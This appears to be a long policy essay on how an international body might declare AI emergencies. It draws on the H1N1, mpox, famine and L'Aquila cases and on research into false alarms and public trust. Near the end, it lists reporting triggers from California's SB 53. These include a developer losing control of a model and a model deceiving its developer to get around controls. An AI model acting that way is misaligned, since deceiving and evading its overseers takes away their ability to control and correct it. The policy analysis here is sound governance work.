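Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government told its neighbours nothing. Two days later, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden measured abnormally high radiation. According to The Option Space, a newsletter that compares past crises for lessons about AI, the Soviet government admitted the accident only under Swedish pressure and did not disclose its full extent until 25 August.

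Sweden found out about the Chernobyl accident because radiation drifted over its territory. It is harder for outsiders to find out when the evidence stays inside the country. In December 2024 Sudan's government suspended its work with the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), the system that UN agencies and aid groups use to grade hunger. A day later the IPC reported famine in five areas of Sudan. It could publish because an independent panel, the Famine Review Committee, judges such cases without needing the government's agreement.

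Governments also have power over the officials who declare emergencies. *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011), the report of a WHO review committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg, describes WHO as both a moral voice for health and a servant of its member states. Those states approve its budget and, every five years, elect its Director-General. Africa CDC's board, which includes health ministers, was due to discuss a new term for the agency's head, Jean Kaseya, in November 2026, during the Ebola epidemic. Wariso (2026), in *What African Countries Should Ask Of Africa CDC's Leadership*, urged governments to demand a documented basis for the decision, whatever it was.

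A state that reports honestly may lose trade and travel as a result. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant of COVID-19 on 24 November 2021, and within days dozens of countries had banned flights from southern Africa, although the variant was already circulating elsewhere. South Africa's foreign ministry said the bans punished the country for its skill in genetic sequencing. Ten years earlier, Fineberg's committee had found that a country faces no legal consequences if it imposes excessive restrictions and refuses to explain them, and called this the most important structural shortcoming of the Regulations. As long as that is true, a declaring body has some reason to worry about what its declaration will do to the affected state, as the committee on Ebola in eastern Congo did in 2019.

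### H1N1: the charge that industry wanted a pandemic

On 11 June 2009 the WHO moved H1N1 influenza to Phase 6, the top of its separate scale for flu pandemics. Some governments had signed contracts obliging them to buy vaccine once the WHO took that step. The pandemic was milder than many experts had feared. In August 2009 advisers to the US president had described a scenario with 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths, the midpoint of which was about five times the later estimate of actual deaths. Britain spent an estimated £1 billion on drugs and vaccines, and manufacturers made £4.5 billion to £6.5 billion in profit from H1N1 vaccines, according to *Academics and competing interests in H1N1 influenza media reporting*.

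Critics suspected that the companies had influenced the decision. Flynn (2010), a British member of parliament, wrote in *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic*, a report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, that the response had distorted public health priorities. The assembly then approved a resolution, *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010), by 60 votes to 1, with one abstention (Intellectual Property Watch, 2010). In it, the assembly said that the WHO had "vastly overestimated" the danger and regretted the WHO's refusal to name the members of its Emergency Committee.

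The WHO had kept the members' names secret to protect them. The chair, John Mackenzie, whose name was public, argued that lobbyists could have approached only him and said none had, Intellectual Property Watch reported. The WHO kept the names secret until the emergency ended in August 2010, then disclosed that five members and one adviser had declared potential conflicts of interest. It had not considered any of these serious enough to exclude them. Fineberg's committee concluded that the secrecy had "paradoxically fed suspicions that the Organization had something to hide".

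The WHO made the suspicion worse by how it handled the definition of a pandemic. The official definition depended only on how widely a disease spread, but a page on the WHO's website referred to "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". The organisation changed some of its online documents without notice, and critics concluded that it had loosened the definition to fit a mild disease.

The review found "no evidence of malfeasance" and no sign that commercial interests had influenced the decisions or tried to. It had access to internal documents and interviewed staff, advisers and vaccine company executives. It also had a weakness, since Mackenzie was at first a member and had to resign. The timing is better evidence against commercial influence than the interviews. The WHO reached Phase 5 on 29 April and waited six weeks to declare Phase 6, until the virus was undeniably spreading in communities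 in several regions. An organisation that wanted to trigger the contracts would hardly have waited so long.

The review also argued that critics should judge the WHO by what it knew at the time. Among 899 patients in Mexican hospitals that spring, 58 became critically ill, many of them young, and 41% of the 58 died. By the cost-loss rule, a declaration on that evidence could be right even though the disease later proved mild. The assembly's complaint that the WHO was slow to revise its view is harder to answer.

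Vaccine contracts tied to Phase 6 gave companies a stake in whether the WHO declared a pandemic. Governments could have avoided this by tying the purchases to a measure of the disease's severity, or to their own later decisions. Officials who design an AI declaration face the same choice with any contract, insurance policy or subsidy that an emergency declaration would trigger.

### Mpox: two bodies with the power to declare

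Since 2022 Africa CDC has had the power to declare a "public health emergency of continental security", in consultation with the affected states. It first used the power in August 2024, for mpox. *From PHEIC to PHECs* (Evaborhene, 2026) reports 17,541 cases and 517 deaths in 13 African countries by then, with cases up 160% from a year earlier. The WHO had ended its own mpox emergency in May 2023, although the virus was still spreading in Congo.

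| | Africa CDC | WHO |
|---|---|---|
| Mpox emergency declared | 13 August 2024 | 14 August 2024 |
| Mpox emergency ended | 22 January 2026 | 5 September 2025 |
| Ebola emergency declared | 18 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 |

Evaborhene argues that a regional body can decide faster and give more weight to African needs, but says it is unclear whether Africa CDC influenced the WHO. Africa CDC's declaration probably made little difference to the WHO's timing, because the WHO's committee was already due to meet the next day, as CIDRAP's *Africa CDC declares public health emergency for mpox* notes. The claim that a regional body decides faster is also weak so far, since each body has been one day ahead of the other once. *Dealing with mpox in southeast Asia* (2024), a journal editorial, criticises the WHO for not acting in July 2024, when Uganda, Rwanda, Kenya and Burundi reported their first cases,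 but Africa CDC didn't declare in July either.

Africa CDC's declaration brought in $10.4 million from African Union governments and 200,000 vaccine doses through a deal with the European Union and the manufacturer Bavarian Nordic. According to Think Global Health, Kaseya wanted to prevent a repeat of COVID-19, when rich countries had bought up the supplies. But a continental declaration cannot compel a foreign manufacturer to sell, so Africa CDC still depended on other governments' goodwill. WHO and Africa CDC soon published a joint response plan, which reduced the risk of contradictory instructions.

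The WHO and Africa CDC disagreed about when to end their mpox emergencies. In February 2025 their committees met a day apart and both advised continuing, the WHO's for three months and Africa CDC's for six (Ngongo, Gaye and colleagues, 2025, *Africa’s second plan to stop mpox outbreaks through intensification, integration, and legacy*). In September the WHO ended its emergency. Its director-general, Tedros, said the most affected countries had built up a lasting capacity to respond (CIDRAP, *WHO winds down mpox public health emergency*). Africa CDC's advisers voted unanimously to keep its emergency in place. Weekly confirmed cases had fallen by 52%, but they were surging in five countries, and the virus had reached six more.

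Africa CDC (2025) also argued that continuing the emergency would preserve political will, mobilise resources and prevent a loss of funding. Those reasons apply to almost any disease at almost any time, and Africa CDC itself coordinates the response and raises money for it. This does not imply bad faith, but people who run a programme tend to see its value clearly, and they should not be the only judges of whether its emergency funding continues. The advisers themselves suggested several alert levels so that officials could stay vigilant without keeping the emergency going.

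The case for a second declaring body depends on what happens when somebody blocks the first. Suppose a second office works alongside the one in the earlier example, which screened 10,000 AI incidents, missed 2 of 20 disasters and raised 499 false alarms. If the second office is equally skilled and its errors are independent of the first's, both will miss the same disaster only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so the expected number of misses falls from 2 to 0.2. But at least one office will raise a false alarm on 9.75% of the harmless incidents, which increases the number of false alarms from 499 to 973.

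Two real offices would usually read the same reports and make many of the same mistakes, so both effects would be smaller. A second office also helps less against political pressure if the same governments can put pressure on both. Africa CDC answers to African states and the WHO to nearly all states, so a government outside Africa has less influence over Africa CDC than over the WHO. Congo belongs to both, so it could put pressure on either.

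### Famine: fixed thresholds and disputed data

The IPC has what the WHO lacks, a set of numerical thresholds that its users agreed on beforehand. Its scale has five phases, and the fifth is famine. An area is in famine when it meets all of these conditions:

- At least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food.
- At least 30% of young children are acutely malnourished by weight for height, or at least 15% by the circumference of the upper arm.
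- Each day, hunger or its interaction with disease kills at least two people in every 10,000, or four in every 10,000 children under five.

Where analysts have clear evidence for two of the conditions and can reasonably infer the third, they may classify "famine with reasonable evidence".

On 23 December 2024 the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the US government created in 1985 and funds, warned of famine in the northernmost part of Gaza. It judged that food shortages and malnutrition had probably already passed the famine thresholds, and expected deaths to pass them between January and March. The next day the US ambassador to Israel, Jack Lew, called the report irresponsible. FEWS NET had assumed that 65,000 to 75,000 people remained in the area, while Lew put the number at 7,000 to 15,000. The US aid agency asked FEWS NET to withdraw the report, and it did, saying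 it would update the analysis.

The population figure mattered a great deal because the death threshold depends on it. The threshold is 14 deaths a day for 70,000 people and two a day for 10,000. A smaller population makes each known death stronger evidence of famine, but it also makes any food that gets through go further. Lew's objection to the data was reasonable, and a scientific reviewer might have raised it too. But a reviewer could not have asked for the report to be withdrawn, and the official who did so represented both the funder and Israel's closest ally. FEWS NET could have left the warning up with a note about the disputed number. A month later the new US administration froze foreign aid, and the network's website went offline for months.

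On 22 August 2025 the IPC announced famine, with reasonable evidence, in Gaza City and the surrounding area. More than half a million people across Gaza faced catastrophic hunger. Surveys in the first half of July had found 16.5% of the city's young children malnourished by arm measurement, just over the 15% threshold. Israel rejected the finding and accused the IPC of halving the malnutrition threshold from 30% and ignoring the threshold for deaths. The IPC replied that the 15% threshold for arm measurements had long been in its rules. It inferred the death rate because Gaza's system for recording deaths had largely collapsed.

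In both cases, fixed numbers shifted the argument from whether the situation was a famine to how many people lived in an area and which measurement of a child to use. That is some improvement, because objectors have to name the figure they think is wrong, and others can check it. But fixed numbers also give a government that controls access a reason to keep surveyors out. The rule on reasonable evidence partly counters this by setting in advance what analysts may infer when someone has prevented the last measurement they need.

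The IPC also had more protection from its funders than FEWS NET, one of its members. The IPC is a partnership of 21 organisations with several donors, whereas one government could silence FEWS NET.

### L'Aquila: scientists on trial

In early 2009, small earthquakes shook the Italian city of L'Aquila for months. Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician, claimed he could predict larger ones from radon gas, and at the end of March the authorities reported him to the police for spreading alarm. On 31 March they convened the national Major Risks Commission in the city. Investigators recorded a telephone call in which Guido Bertolaso, the head of civil protection, described the meeting as a media operation to calm the public.

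Before the scientists met, Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told a television interviewer that the scientific community saw no danger because the tremors were releasing energy. That reasoning was wrong. He also agreed that residents should relax with a glass of wine. On 6 April a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed more than 300 people. Some families said their relatives would have slept outdoors, as local people often did after strong tremors, if officials had not reassured them.

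In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The prosecutors had accused them of assessing the risk superficially and reassuring people falsely, though many news reports said that Italy had punished scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. The commission's president, the physicist Luciano Maiani, resigned after the verdict, saying that its members could not work in such conditions. An appeal court acquitted the six scientists in November 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year later.

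Within one week, the authorities had pursued a man for warning and experts had given reassurance for which a court later convicted them. Punishing experts for false alarms pushes them towards silence, while punishing them for misses pushes them to warn too often. A cautious expert who faces both risks may decline to advise. The deputy's interview also shows how an official can claim scientists' support before they have reached a view. A body can prevent this by publishing its experts' conclusions in their own words.

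### Who would press for and against an AI declaration

On 23 September 2026 the UN Security Council heard from the heads of two leading AI developers. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity. Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "We could lose control of the future to AI." Both asked governments for safeguards, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), an Associated Press story. Amodei wanted common standards for testing, for loss of control and for misuse, and a way to verify what models can do. These measures would give a declaring body much of its evidence, but they would not create that body.

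The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the companies were right and promised to put AI control at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create a new global governance structure. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against rival technology blocs and recommended open-source models.

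The United States and China host most of the leading developers, and both are permanent members of the Security Council. Either could veto a resolution finding that one of its own companies' models threatened peace. They can also block candidates for Secretary-General, so a UN coordinator of the kind Truby proposes would work for somebody who had needed their approval. A declaration that restricted downloadable models would hurt China's approach in particular. One that ordered American companies to switch off services would meet the objection Kratsios has already stated.

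Developers' general support for safeguards is a poor guide to how they would behave in a particular case. A company that asks for global rules would still have strong reasons to dispute a finding that its own model had caused an emergency, and might welcome the same finding about a competitor. The vaccine makers of 2009 stood to gain from a declaration but did not control the evidence for it. An AI developer would bear much of the burden of a declaration and would also hold the logs. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that governments cannot coordinate against threats they cannot see.

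Other people would press the body to declare early. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that rapid progress on governing AI may become possible only after a crisis, because the United States and China will not otherwise accept limits. They recommend having draft treaties ready, though they also say that crises are not desirable and warn against panic and misattribution. They observe in their Chatham House paper that calling an event a crisis widens the range of measures that seem legitimate, and that the opportunity to adopt them closes as attention moves on. Anyone who accepts their argument therefore has a reason, unconnected with the danger, to want an ambiguous incident declared a crisis quickly.

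The plan could easily fail. The Option Space contrasts Chernobyl, after which governments agreed two conventions within five months, with the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. About 140,000 people left their homes there and American regulators tightened their rules, but no treaty followed because the harm did not cross a border. The Chatham House paper also finds that crises with disputed origins are among the least likely to lead to lasting agreements. A declaration based on thin evidence would probably start with a dispute about the crisis's origin. Campaigners for regulation therefore have a practical reason to insist on strong evidence, although they may not feel it during an incident.

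### Protections for the declaring body

Fineberg's committee recommended disclosing the names and interests of experts when the WHO proposes to appoint them, with a trial period for public comment, while keeping their discussions private. That balance seems about right. A body can also publish its written reasons and the totals of any vote, as the WHO did for mpox in 2022, without revealing how each member voted. If individual votes were published, a government could use them to punish an expert whose salary it pays.

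Conflicts of interest will be harder to manage for AI than for influenza, because many of the people who understand the most capable models work for the companies that build them, or used to. The Council of Europe's assembly wanted to exclude everyone with a conflict from sensitive decisions. Applying that rule strictly could leave a panel that cannot interpret the models' logs. Experts with conflicts could instead give evidence and answer questions but not vote.

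Under the WHO's rules, an affected state can argue its case but cannot veto a declaration. This is the most important protection against political pressure, and AI rules should extend it to the developer. It does little if the state or the company can withhold the facts, so the declaring body needs other sources, such as cloud companies, victims and foreign security institutes. It also needs a rule like the IPC's on what it may infer when somebody refuses access. That rule must allow for innocent reasons, since a company may withhold records to protect its users' privacy or to avoid revealing a security flaw.

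The declaring body's money should come from several sources, on terms that no donor can change during a dispute. Fineberg's committee complained that donors' restrictions on their gifts limited what the WHO could do in an emergency, and in 2022 governments agreed to raise their compulsory dues, in stages, to half of its core budget. The Council of Europe's assembly suggested a compulsory contribution from drug companies for independent research and advice. If governments collected a similar levy from AI developers by law, the developers could not withhold money when they disliked a finding. The levy would tie the body's budget to the industry's growth, but that is a smaller problem.

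If several bodies had the power to declare an emergency, one government would find it harder to block them all, but there would be more false alarms and perhaps contradictory orders. An arrangement with fewer of these drawbacks would leave the declaration to one body but allow several others, such as regional organisations and national AI institutes, to require it to meet within a day or two and publish an answer. A refusal to declare would then be as public as a declaration, and officials could no longer avoid criticism simply by not meeting.

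UN officials have immunity from lawsuits and prosecution for their official acts, but the national scientists, company engineers and cloud technicians who supply the evidence generally do not. Governments could protect anyone who gives the declaring body an honest assessment, even if it proves wrong, while still allowing punishment for deliberate lies. Such a rule would have spared the six scientists at L'Aquila years of trials, though it would not have stopped Bertolaso from calling the meeting to calm the public.

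## What false alarms do to trust and response

Shlomo Breznitz, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, ran experiments in which he threatened people with pain and then cancelled the shocks. He found that every false alarm made the warning system less credible, according to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*. His 1984 book *Cry Wolf* described the mechanism that researchers have been testing ever since. People who believe a warning immediately feel fear and put effort into responding. If nothing happens, they trust the source less and do less about its next warning. PrepareCenter's *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing by Brenda Mackie for University College London's Warning Research Centre, adds that people who acted on a false alarm can feel foolish for having believed it.

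If Breznitz was right, people will gradually stop responding to a body that declares emergencies at low probabilities, as the cost-loss rule often recommends, and each drop in response can raise the body's best threshold. Studies of this cry-wolf effect using experiments, casualty records and surveys have had conflicting results.

### Experiments

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, asked students to use temperature forecasts to decide whether to salt a town's roads on each of 60 simulated winter nights. Salting cost $1,000, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000, so it paid to salt whenever the chance of a freeze was 20% or more. Most students also received advice from a computerised aid, and the researchers varied the probability of a freeze at which it recommended salting. Half of these students also saw the probability of a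 freeze.

The table comes from the full results for 354 students in LeClerc's 2014 doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*. The number of missed freezes follows from his counts.

| Aid recommends salt at | Warnings | False alarms | Freezes missed, of 18 | Expected cost per night, advice only | Expected cost per night, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
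| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | $1,042 | $997 |

Students who received 56 weather warnings trusted and followed the warning aid less than those who received 45, although their false alarm ratios were similar, at 68% and 64% respectively. The Society for Risk Analysis' *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015) describes the effect as moderate and quotes LeClerc and Joslyn calling false alarms "a subtle contributing factor" when people ignore weather warnings.

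Some of that reaction was sensible. Only two of the 11 extra warnings (18%) came before a freeze, just under the rate at which salting paid off. But the students overreacted. Those with the 10% aid did no better than students with no aid, and both groups spent more than the $1,000 a night it would have cost to always salt every road.

Roulston and Smith proposed raising the warning threshold to win back people tired of false alarms. In what LeClerc believed was the first controlled experiment to test the idea, raising the threshold from 20% to 30% did not significantly improve students' decisions, trust or willingness to follow the advice. At 40%, the aid missed 11 of the 18 freezes, and students followed its advice no more often than students without an aid happened to make the same choice.

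Telling students the probability worked better. At the 20% setting, it saved them $59 a night and made them more likely to follow the advice. But giving a probability can backfire when the right threshold for acting is low. In an earlier version of the game, students who saw that the chance of a freeze was between about 17% and 23% salted less than students who saw only the temperature, although salting was worth the money at those odds. One chance in five probably sounded too small to spend money on. Adding a recommendation to salt reduced this problem. The problem would be much worse for a body that declared an AI emergency at 2%, so it would have to publish the probability and explain why such a small number was enough.

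Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, ran a larger experiment with 2,000 people in Britain. Each participant went through ten imaginary seasons. In each, they had 500 points, worth £5, saw the forecast probability of extreme weather, and said how much they would pay for full protection. Anyone without protection in an extreme season lost all of that season's points. Only one randomly chosen season counted for payment. One group had accurate forecasts for the first nine seasons, and another had forecasts that raised far too many alarms, but everyone had an accurate forecast in the tenth.

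When that last forecast carried a warning, people with a history of false alarms offered 305 points, compared with 330 in the accurate group. Their false alarm ratio had been about 58%, against 25% in the accurate group, so more than doubling the ratio cut spending on protection by 8%. The difference was small, at a fifth of a standard deviation. The forecast probability had a larger effect, with people in both groups offering more when the forecast was worse. False alarms in the first three seasons affected the final decision about as much as those in the last three.

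### Tornadoes, hurricanes and a missile

About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, and this false alarm ratio varies from place to place. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used that variation to study tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They estimated 12 to 29% more deaths and 14 to 32% more injuries where the local ratio was one standard deviation higher, other things being equal. False alarms and warning time had effects of about the same size, so they concluded that the National Weather Service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

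Studies of tornado casualties cover actual deaths, which experiments can't, but their evidence is indirect. Casualty records show who was hurt but not who heard a warning and ignored it. Places with many false alarms may also differ in other ways. In some regions, for example, tornadoes may be harder both to forecast and to see coming.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned 804 households within weeks of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010 and asked what people had done. People were less likely to have acted in counties with a higher false alarm ratio. The researchers estimated that a ratio ten percentage points higher reduced the odds of taking any protective action by about 18%, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing by about 39%.

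They believed this was the first quantitative evidence of a direct link between the false alarm ratio and behaviour, and urged caution about it. Only 11% of the households they tried took part, and women and people over 65 were over-represented. Having an emergency plan also seemed to matter, since households without one had less than half the odds of acting, a difference as large as the one estimated for a ratio 38 points higher.

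Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found that neither a county's false alarm ratio nor the number of warnings it had received predicted whether people had acted. After a false alarm, people mostly reported relief and gratitude, and no more anger than during the warning itself. About 58% said that after a false alarm they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, although 44% said they would be more critical of them. These answers are intentions, and people tend to overstate how sensibly they will act.

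Studies of hurricanes have also mostly found no cry-wolf effect. In 1996, officials told people on the Carolina coast to leave for two hurricanes, Bertha and Fran, less than two months apart. Both struck North Carolina, so many South Carolinians evacuated unnecessarily both times. Dow and Cutter (1998) surveyed residents and found that false alarms had little influence on their decisions. According to LeClerc, people preferred to rely on their own tolerance for risk and felt that official warnings did not account for their circumstances. He also cites a review by Baker (1991), which found that most people who evacuate unnecessarily will evacuate again.

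The false alarm closest in scale to a mistaken AI declaration happened in Hawaii on 13 January 2018. At 8:08 that morning, a local agency accidentally sent a phone alert warning that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. A correction followed 38 minutes later. Some people telephoned relatives to say goodbye, and a few went to the beach to drink wine. DeYoung, Sutton and others surveyed residents afterwards and found that many had looked for confirmation from neighbours or online before deciding what to do. Nautilus reports that at least one resident said he could never trust the agency again, while others said they would be better prepared next time. Hawaii has had no second missile alert, so nobody knows which reaction would be more common if there were one.

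### Why the results conflict

Part of the conflict comes from whether researchers measured the official false alarm ratio or people's perception of it. Lim and colleagues found that people put the ratio at 39% on average when the true figure for their counties was about 87%, and the correlation between the two was close to zero. In the survey by Trainor and colleagues, 65% of people rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 to 10. People are unlikely to resent a record they do not know, and their estimates did not predict what they did, so it is unclear how the true ratio could have affected them. The true ratio may work through habits that people do not notice, or it may stand in for some other difference between counties.

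People's perceptions of the false alarm ratio are also hard to interpret. Jauernic and van den Broeke (2017) found that people who thought false alarms were common were less likely to shelter, whereas Lim and colleagues found that they were slightly more likely to act. In the second result, acting on warnings could be what makes false alarms seem common, since somebody who goes down to the cellar at every warning has more reason to remember the times nothing happened. The south-eastern survey was also a weak test of the true ratio. About 30% of its respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning had been a false alarm, and few lived where warnings were usually right. If the effect appears mainly when people compare a fairly reliable service with an unreliable one, this sample would have missed it.

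People also distinguish between close calls and errors. Trainor and colleagues asked respondents what a false alarm was. About 41% described a reasonable warning of something that did not happen, such as a funnel cloud that never touched down. Another 35% described a warning that nobody should have given, and some of them said the forecasters had lied. About 7% thought of a test or a broken siren.

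A hurricane that turns away is a visible close call, because everybody has watched it on television for days. The opposite happened in Carnation, a Washington State town of about 2,000 people downstream of a dam. In July 2020 a crew working on the dam's warning system accidentally set off the siren, and a recorded voice announced that the dam had failed. Cars jammed the road out of town. Seven more false alarms followed in less than four years, and nothing had ever been wrong with the dam. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site on higher ground and found, in his words, that "nobody's coming up". One town proves little, but Carnation met every condition of Breznitz's theory. The alarms were frequent, they were plainly mistaken, and residents who obeyed the first one had believed they might die.

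The burden of responding doesn't clearly explain the remaining differences in how people react to false alarms. If it did, false hurricane alarms should annoy people more than false tornado alarms, because leaving home for a hurricane can take days and a lot of money, while sheltering from a tornado takes a few minutes. The evidence, if anything, points the other way, since hurricane evacuees generally said they would go again. None of these studies varied the burden while keeping everything else the same, so they can't separate its effect from that of the difference between a close call and an error. Reluctance to take on the burden can also look like lost trust. The Society for Risk Analysis notes that people who refuse to evacuate mention travel expenses, dangerous roads and looting, any of which would keep them at home even if the forecasters had never been wrong. The two million people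 whom Japanese towns told to leave the coast in July 2025 would be a good group to ask about their reasons for leaving or staying.

How people react to false alarms also depends on what is at stake for them. In the south-eastern survey, people in mobile homes, which offer little protection from a tornado, were less likely than others to say a false alarm would make them second-guess the next warning.

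The studies support a modest cry-wolf effect, which seems strongest when false alarms are frequent and look like mistakes. They do not show that people stop responding altogether, as the villagers do in the fable. Even a modest effect can be important. If 8% fewer people in a tornado's path took cover, casualties would rise measurably, which may be why Simmons and Sutter found a larger effect than the experiments suggest.

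### Trust after a miss

A body that worries only about false alarms will warn too rarely, so it also needs to know how missed warnings affect trust and response. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues gave a third group of participants forecasts that missed far too many extreme seasons. The table shows how many points out of 500 each group offered for protection in the tenth season.

| Forecasts in the first nine seasons | Offer after a warning | Offer after no warning |
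|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 330 | 170 |
| Too many false alarms | 305 | 170 |
| Too many misses | 349 | 202 |

False alarms made people respond less to warnings but did not affect what they did when there was no warning. Misses made people protect themselves more whether or not there was a warning. The researchers had expected people who had lost faith in the forecasts to discount the warnings too, but participants apparently concluded that the forecasts were always too optimistic and corrected for it. This effect was small, and recent misses mattered more than early ones, whereas the effect of false alarms persisted.

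These participants protected themselves more, but they were also less sensitive to the probability once they had a warning, and paid heavily whether the forecast was 60% or 85%. Governments that had suffered an undeclared AI disaster might likewise overreact by imposing their own restrictions without waiting for the declaring body, and at full strength even for minor incidents, which would be quite expensive.

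The experiment was much milder than a real miss. Participants saw a screen telling them that the season had been extreme, and did not learn what they had earned until the end. In L'Aquila, families lost relatives whom officials had reassured. In a survey about tornado warnings, Ripberger and others (2015) found that both false alarms and missed tornadoes were associated with lower trust in the National Weather Service, which was in turn associated with weaker intentions to respond to future warnings. In the road-salting game, students using the 40% aid, which missed 11 freezes, trusted it about as much as students using the 30% aid trusted theirs, but followed it less. A survey that measures only trust may therefore fail to show that people are following warnings less.

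Nobody has worked out how many false alarms damage a warning service as much as one missed event. The answer must depend on how much harm the missed event causes, so an answer for frost or tornadoes would not apply to AI.

### What to tell people afterwards

PrepareCenter recommends explaining why a warning turned out to be false. It says, without giving figures, that people who understand the reason will usually respond just as readily the next time. Research on cars offers some support. According to LeClerc, drivers put up with false alarms from a warning system better if they could recognise what had set it off. The tornado surveys are less clear. People who saw false alarms as reasonable warnings tended to believe there were fewer of them, but they were no more likely to take cover.

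Warning services often don't explain their false alarms. Trainor and colleagues pointed out that the National Weather Service broadcasts its tornado warnings widely but had no official way of telling the public that one had been false, or why. People had to work it out from the weather and the local news. That probably helps to explain why their estimates were so far off, and their ignorance seems to have helped the service. A body that declares AI emergencies could not rely on this, because governments and newspapers would know if no disaster had followed.

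After a false alarm, people first need a quick correction. In Hawaii the correction took 38 minutes. In Carnation the siren sounded for more than 40 minutes, and while it did, one resident who had resigned herself to drowning heard from a passing driver that someone on Facebook had said it was false. A declaring body should therefore have a cancellation message, and the authority to send it, ready in advance. In a real case, though, it must keep looking for signs of danger after it cancels the alert.

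The longer explanation should start with what the body knew when it declared the emergency. If it published a probability of 5% then, it can remind people that it expected to be wrong 19 times out of 20. Without a published number, the same reminder sounds like an excuse. PrepareCenter compares a warning to fire insurance, which people don't consider wasted when their house doesn't burn down. The body should also admit its errors. If an analyst misread a log file, calling the event a close call would feed the suspicion, which some people in the tornado survey already had, that officials lie about such events.

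Whether people accept the explanation will depend on how much they already trust the declaring body. In the tornado survey, people who trusted their local weather providers believed false alarms were rarer, whatever the true ratio was. A government that distrusts the declaring body may well overcount false alarms by including close calls, or even successful containments.

### Governments, firms and markets

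All of these studies measured students, online volunteers or householders. None of the controlled studies tested how a government, company or financial market responds after a false alarm, but the first people to receive an AI declaration would mostly be officials and executives.

The most obvious difference is that international emergencies are rarely declared. Participants in the experiments learned from nine seasons or 60 nights, and an Alabama household may hear several tornado warnings a year. The WHO declared nine emergencies in 17 years. A health minister might see one while in office, and so has little chance to learn a false alarm ratio from experience. The minister will rely on advisers, predecessors and the press, so a single notorious false alarm could have far more influence than one event should. The minister may also have forgotten it. The research on repeated alarms doesn't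 show which is more likely, and the Hawaii missile alert, the best example of a single frightening mistake, produced both reactions.

Even if formal declarations were rare, they would arrive among many other warnings. US authorities sent more than 84,000 emergency alerts to phones in the alert system's first decade. Jeannette Sutton, who studies disaster warnings, worries that people who turn alerts off because they get too many about missing people will also miss tornado warnings. Governments might lump a formal declaration together with warnings from AI companies, campaigners and UN officials, and the declaring body would then lose trust because of other people's false alarms. Nobody seems to have tested whether governments react this way.

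Unlike householders, governments can employ people to read the evidence and can question the declaring body in private. A published probability should therefore be more useful to a ministry than to students managing a salt budget, although officials, like anyone else, may treat a 2% chance as no chance. Governments can also prepare. American households with emergency plans are more likely to act, though the plans may not be the cause. But a government that has already decided how to respond to a declaration has less need to consider, when one comes, whether the last one was right.

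Companies also differ from households in that some would have to comply. If a declaration legally required a developer to switch off a service, the developer could not quietly ignore it the way a resident of Carnation ignores a siren. Loss of trust would show up elsewhere, perhaps in court cases, lobbying to narrow the body's powers, or slower reporting of the next incident. A study that looked only at compliance would miss this cry-wolf effect.

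Market reactions are harder still to predict. Traders respond to what they expect other traders to do, so share prices could fall after a declaration that hardly anyone believed. If repeated false alarms made investors calmer, later ones would cost less, which would be partly a gain. The closest precedent is probably Mammoth Lakes in 1982, where house prices fell after a low-level volcano notice, but that was one notice in one town during a recession.

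Some of the missing evidence would be easy to collect. Researchers could run a version of the road-salting game with civil servants, company security teams and fund managers, who would decide whether to restrict an AI service instead of whether to salt roads. The number of false alarms before the real one would vary. Participants would know it was a game, as LeClerc's students did. But before a declaring body had to rely on the answer, researchers would learn whether officials react to false alarms as students do.

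## Criteria proposed for AI emergencies

California, New York, the European Union and China have each defined serious AI incidents. Companies use these definitions to work out when they must report to a regulator or how to respond. An incident that meets one of the definitions does not lead to an emergency declaration.

### Incidents that companies must report

The best-known numbers come from California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, list the four kinds of incident that a developer must report, and the numbers set the level of harm for only one of them:

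- Somebody steals or gains access to a model's weights, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk, as defined by those numbers, becomes real.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A developer must therefore report a theft if it has injured even one person, but not if it has hurt nobody. The developer usually has 15 days to report, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, allows 72 hours, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026).

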